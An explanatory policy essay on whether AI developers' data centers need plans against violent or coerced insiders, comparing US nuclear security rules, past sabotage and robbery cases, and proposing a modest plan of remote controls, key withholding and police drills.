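Approval rules and data egress limits can stop a coerced employee at a keyboard, but they do little against an employee who attacks a colleague in a server hall or a gang that forces a technician to open the door. The IAEA would class the attacker as an active, violent insider because he is willing to use force against people. The technician is a coerced insider who uses no force, even if the gang is armed.

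There is no public record of a violent attack by an insider, or of intruders attacking staff, at any AI developer's data center. But violent insiders have struck in other industries, and robbers have beaten and tied up data center staff, so developers have some reason to plan for both. On present evidence, a cheap plan built around remote controls and the local police makes more sense than a guard force like those at nuclear plants.

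### Who can enter, and what force could achieve

Technicians enter the server halls to replace failed parts, guards control the doors and watch the cameras, and contractors such as electricians, cooling engineers and cleaners visit regularly. A researcher who can copy the model weights usually works over a network and may never enter the building. A gang that forces a technician to open a server hall is therefore not necessarily closer to the weights.

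An AI developer may not employ any of the people in the data center it uses. TecnoAndroid's *Data center Lake Mariner, incendio e idranti a secco* describes a site in New York State whose backers are counting partly on Anthropic's demand for computing power. TeraWulf owns and manages the site, and Fluidstack will operate it. TeraWulf's project manager told the local planning board in 2024 to expect 35 to 40 permanent staff at a site that could draw up to 500 megawatts. Construction takes many more people, often several hundred for a year or so. A developer that wants vetted guards or police drills at such a site would have to write them into its contracts.

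Force could stop a training run, destroy equipment or remove hardware. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a sudden stop loses only the work done since the last copy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a site has 100,000 chips costing $2 an hour each. If the company saves a copy every hour, a sudden stop wastes at most $200,000 of computing. If the site then stays shut for a week, the idle chips cost another $33.6 million. Damage that takes months to repair would cost far more, so destruction is the main danger.

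Removing hardware is slow. A server with eight leading AI chips costs roughly $300,000 and weighs about 130 kilograms. A van that carries a ton could take seven of them, worth about $2 million. The Northern Bank gang took many times that amount in cash in two van trips.

### What US nuclear rules require

The federal regulation 10 CFR 73.1, *Purpose and scope*, publicly outlines the American design basis threat for nuclear plants and material. It describes attackers who are well trained, "willing to kill or be killed", and able to attack in several groups through several entrances. They may have automatic weapons, explosives and help from knowledgeable insiders.

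Inside help can be passive or active. The regulation's examples of active help are letting attackers in and out, disabling alarms and communications, and taking part in the violence. Like the IAEA's types, these categories don't depend on motive, so a coerced employee who opens a gate counts the same as a willing one. The regulation separately lists "an internal threat" without elaborating, so operators also have to consider an insider who acts without an outside team.

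The number of attackers or insiders an operator should expect is secret and has changed over time. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the threat in the 1990s consisted of three attackers and one passive insider. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider 12 factors, including help from several employees of the facility. The NRC says that it considered all 12 and incorporated them "as appropriate", so it is unclear whether operators must now defeat several insiders at once.

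Nuclear plants must keep at least ten armed responders available at all times and monitor the reliability of staff who can enter unescorted. Operators strengthened patrols, training and access checks after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued new orders in 2003. The commission stages mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises, at each plant at least once every three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* traces this requirement to the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

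Under another federal regulation, even nuclear plant operators need not defend against an attack by an enemy of the United States, which is the government's job. A data center company could reasonably do the same and leave missiles out of its own plans.

The nuclear rules exist mainly because an attack on a reactor could release radiation that harms people for miles around, and stolen nuclear material could end up in a bomb. Wrecking a data center mostly hurts its owner and customers, who can decide how much protection is worth buying. The argument for holding developers to a similar standard is stronger for model weights, because a stolen model could harm people who had no say in how the company guarded it. But thieves have quieter ways to steal weights than an armed assault.

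### Insiders at nuclear sites

The two best-known cases of insider sabotage at nuclear power plants involved no force against staff. Rodney Wilkinson made drawings of the pipes at the Koeberg plant near Cape Town while it was under construction. He bombed the plant in December 1982 for the armed wing of the African National Congress, which was fighting apartheid. According to the Mail & Guardian, he joined the workforce twice, and his job gave him access to sensitive areas both times.

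Wilkinson and his handlers insisted that nobody should get hurt. According to Daily Maverick (2020), he drove four limpet mines onto the Koeberg nuclear power station site in a hidden compartment of his Renault, then carried them into the plant under his overalls. He set them to explode 24 hours later, when the plant would be almost empty. Its reactors had not yet started up. The explosions caused at least R500 million of damage, and South African History Online's *ANC attacks Koeberg nuclear power station* records no reported injuries.

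Much of the detail comes from Wilkinson, who warned in an interview for Carrim's *MK Special Operations Unit Project* that he might remember the story as others had told it, and that he wasn't sure in what order he planted the mines. A plant executive later claimed that managers had foreseen an attack and identified December 16 as the likely date. Wilkinson still walked in through the gate without being caught.

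In August 2014, someone opened a valve at the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium and drained about 65,000 liters of oil from the turbine, which then overheated. The reactor shut down automatically and stayed offline until December. Investigators suspected an insider, but nobody has publicly established who did it or why. It could have been a coerced employee, a disgruntled one or someone with a political aim.

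The Doel investigation drew attention to Ilyass Boughalab, a contractor's technician who had passed a security check and worked in the plant's secure area. He left in 2012 to fight with jihadists in Syria, so he could not have opened the valve. Sharif Mobley, an American, worked as a laborer at several US nuclear plants before he moved to Yemen. The authorities there arrested him over suspected links to al-Qaeda and accused him of killing a guard during an escape attempt. American officials found no sign that he had harmed the plants. Both cases show that extremists can pass vetting, or that vetted workers can become extremists later. But the political scientists Thomas Hegghammer and Andreas Hoelstad Dæhli, in a book edited by Bunn and Sagan, found little sign that jihadist groups had tried to recruit nuclear insiders.

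The nuclear case closest to an armed attack with inside help is the 2007 raid on Pelindaba, a South African research site that stores weapons-usable uranium. Two armed groups attacked the site, and one shot an employee. The Center for Public Integrity reports that several US officials believed the raid nearly succeeded because one or more insiders had helped. South African officials have treated it as an attempted burglary. If the American officials are right, the insiders probably gave information or dealt with alarms, but nobody knows whether anyone had threatened them.

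Aviation employees have used deadly force against colleagues. After USAir fired David Burke in 1987, he used an airline ID he had not returned to get a gun past security. He shot his former boss and the pilots on a flight in California, and all 43 people on board died. In 1994 Auburn Calloway, a FedEx flight engineer facing a disciplinary hearing, attacked the crew of a cargo plane with hammers, but they overpowered him and landed. Both men had personal grievances. Burke's case suggests an easy precaution, cancelling a person's badge before telling them they are fired.

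### Attacks on data centers so far

Nearly all publicly known violence against data centers came from outsiders. In 2021 Seth Pendley plotted to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia, hoping to "kill off about 70% of the internet". He tried to buy explosives from an undercover FBI employee. The Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers* mentions a hand-drawn map and a plan to disguise his car, but no help from anyone who worked at the site.

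The 2026 cases look similar:

- In April, the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's house allegedly went on to OpenAI's headquarters and smashed at its glass doors with a chair. He told guards he meant to "burn it down", according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*.
- In June, Xander McLendon allegedly broke into a substation in Mesa, Arizona, that serves data centers, and burned himself while installing an explosive device. He called 911. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) puts the damage at $150,000, and his trial is due to start in March.
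- In November, protesters broke through the fence of a Microsoft data center under construction in Amsterdam. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reports 150 to 200 arrests.

Governments have done much more damage with attacks that needed no help from insiders. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which Fortune (2026) describes as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in a war. Russia destroyed a data center in Kyiv in September, and Ukraine hit three run by the Russian company Yandex in October.

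The insiders in recent cases worked quietly. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an OpenAI conference room, allegedly went near the room about half a dozen times in September without permission to use it. The room had no camera at the time, according to KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). A New Jersey engineer sabotaged his employer's network by deleting administrator accounts and resetting hundreds of passwords, and demanded 20 bitcoin. A judge sentenced him to 32 months in prison, according to Townsend's *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (2026).

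Two older robberies come closer to the scenario of a gang forcing its way past staff. In 2007 masked robbers sawed through a wall at C I Host, a data center company in Chicago. The company told its customers that the robbers had beaten the night manager and shocked him with a stun gun before taking servers. The same year, men dressed as police officers talked their way into a Verizon data center in London, tied up the staff and took equipment. Both groups seem to have wanted hardware to sell, and neither is known to have had inside help.

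### Testing the reasons to plan

People who want developers to plan for violent insiders can point to the value of each site, the number of people who work there, rising hostility, and how useful an insider would be to an armed gang.

A data center may be worth billions to its owner, but a robber could take only a few vanloads of heavy equipment. A saboteur has more to gain, especially in wartime, when experts told Axios that the Pentagon and other agencies could struggle to replace lost data centers (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026).

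A large industry workforce makes it more likely that some site employs a violent person, but not that any particular site does. Nearly 3,000 US data centers were planned or under construction in late 2025, according to Axios. An NBC News survey cited by SOFX found that 46 percent of registered voters had negative views of AI. If each site employed 600 people during construction, 46 percent of them shared that view, and one in 100,000 of those would use force at work (an invented rate), the industry would employ about eight such people, but any one site would have less than a 0.3 percent chance of employing one. This favors cheap measures at every site over expensive ones at a few.

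Hostility has clearly grown, although much of it is aimed at people outside the industry. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests at public meetings. According to SOFX, an intelligence center in Northern Virginia has reported "pre-operational planning" against data centers by anti-government extremists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that a police intelligence report from the Philadelphia area, which relied on news articles, a journal article and open-source reports, had "medium confidence" in a threat to data centers there but identified no specific plans. These warnings and Liferaft's count of online threats are mostly about outsiders, so they are weak evidence about employees. A hostile contractor could still take a job to cause damage, much as Wilkinson rejoined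 the workforce at Koeberg.

An insider would help an armed gang but isn't essential. The Chicago robbers cut through a wall, and the London robbers wore uniforms. As sites get stronger walls and better checks on visitors, gangs have more reason to threaten someone who can open the door, as banks discovered when they improved their vaults. This seems to be the best argument for planning, and it supports preparing for a coerced technician more than for an employee who brings a gun.

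### Testing the reasons not to

Skeptics of violent insider scenarios at data centers say that violence attracts attention, that thieves can get model weights without it, that computing work can move to other sites, and that no such case has ever occurred.

An alarm only helps if someone can act on it in time. Suppose an alarm sounds when a gang enters, locked doors delay the gang for eight minutes, and armed police take 20 minutes to arrive. The gang then has 12 minutes among the machines, which is too short to load many servers but long enough to do expensive damage. It is also plenty of time for an operator in another city to cut the site's access to anything secret.

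The claim that stealing weights doesn't require force holds up well. An employee with access can copy them quietly, while the company would notice an armed raid immediately. Encryption makes a raid even less useful, because a thief who takes an encrypted disk without the key can't run the weights on it.

Thieves who steal a server with encrypted weights may be able to recover the key if it is stored in the same machine, but if servers have to request the key from another site whenever they start up, staff there can refuse after a robbery. Encrypting stored data doesn't protect weights in use, since a chip normally needs a readable copy in memory to run the model. That copy vanishes soon after the power goes off, so thieves who unplug a server and carry it away usually lose it. RAND recommends confidential computing, which uses hardware protections to shield the weights while the model is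 running.

Force could become more attractive to an insider where other controls work well. If two technicians must approve an action, a violent insider has a reason to threaten the second one, which is another argument for keeping approvers in different cities.

Whether a company can move its work elsewhere depends on what it arranged beforehand. MiroHost, the Ukrainian company whose Kyiv data center Russia destroyed, had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Only about one customer in 20 suffered, according to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*. When a data center in Strasbourg burned in 2021, many customers lost their data forever because their backups were in the same building, and DW reports that more than 3.6 million websites went down. A large training run is harder to move than a website because it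 needs tens of thousands of chips wired closely together. A developer could restart a run elsewhere from a saved copy only if it had a second cluster of that size to spare.

The lack of known cases is better evidence against violent insiders than against coerced ones. The police, paramedics and local reporters would probably hear about an armed assault, whereas a theft under duress could go unreported for years. But large AI data centers are so new that even a record with no attacks doesn't prove much.

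### What operators and governments propose

Data center operators already spend heavily on keeping people out. Google says less than 1 percent of its employees ever enter one of its data centers. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Stokel-Walker that most of the industry's security standards focus on limiting physical access. He wants the standards to cover drones and missiles too. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, suggested screens around generators and nets over equipment. These measures would not protect against an employee who is already inside.

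The proposals written specifically for AI also concentrate on outsiders and quiet theft. RAND's 2024 list of attacks on model weights includes an armed break-in, but most of the report covers subtler methods. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, the Harris brothers relayed a claim by people with special forces experience that a cheap attack could put a large AI site out of action for months. The US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security data centers that serve the military and intelligence agencies. None of these documents includes a plan for what to do if a gang forces a technician to open the door.

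Some sites lack more basic preparation. When an unfinished building at Lake Mariner caught fire in June, firefighters found no working alarm, no fire suppression and three dry hydrants. Their commander, Steve Matisz, said nobody could tell them what was burning. TeraWulf said it was responsible for emergency planning with local responders and listed improvements, including more hydrants. In mid-August, Matisz said the hydrants were still dry as far as he knew. A police team sent there to free a hostage would have needed to know at least as much about the building as the firefighters needed to.

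### A modest plan

A company could write a full design basis threat on the nuclear model or prepare for a few likely situations.

| | Nuclear-style plan | Modest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Trained, armed groups, possibly with an insider who fights | One violent employee, or a small gang with a hostage |
| Guards | Enough armed staff to defeat the attackers | Vetted staff who notice trouble, lock doors and call the police |
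| Testing | Mock assaults | A yearly exercise with local police and firefighters |
| Protecting weights | Keep attackers out of the building | Cut access and withhold keys from another site |
| Main weakness | Cost, and more armed people inside | Attackers could still wreck equipment |

Ten armed posts staffed around the clock need about 50 guards, because covering one post for all 168 hours of a week takes about five people once vacations are counted. Lake Mariner would then have more guards than permanent staff. A guard could also be the attacker, and would have access, authority and possibly a gun. In 1984, two of Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her dead. A company should vet guards at least as carefully as the technicians they protect, and no guard should be able to switch off cameras or alarms alone.

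The remote control room is probably the most useful part of the modest plan. Staff there can cancel badges, end logins and refuse to release encryption keys, and a gang on site can't point a gun at them. But the New Jersey engineer did his damage with the same kind of power over accounts and passwords. The company should therefore require two people to approve the most drastic steps, and should be able to undo them. If staff cut access too early, the company should lose a few hours of work at most, and never the only saved copy of a model.

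Drills are inexpensive and help prepare for fires as well as robberies. Police need floor plans, a way in, and a contact who can view the camera feeds from off-site. They also need to know that someone who opens a door may be acting under threat, so they don't mistake that person for one of the robbers.

The company should tell all staff that nothing in the building is worth a life. A technician who is held at gunpoint, or whose family is held hostage, should open the door and hand over whatever hardware the robbers want. This rule is easy to follow if the data on the servers is encrypted, because the company then loses only money. It is much harder to follow if the robbers demand the decryption keys. American prisons often refuse to open a gate on the orders of a hostage, even a senior officer, so that prisoners gain nothing by taking one. A data center could likewise refuse to release keys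 on a hostage's orders, but, as with a time lock, robbers who don't believe in the rule might hurt the hostage. The company should agree with the police beforehand who would speak to the robbers and what they could offer instead of the keys.
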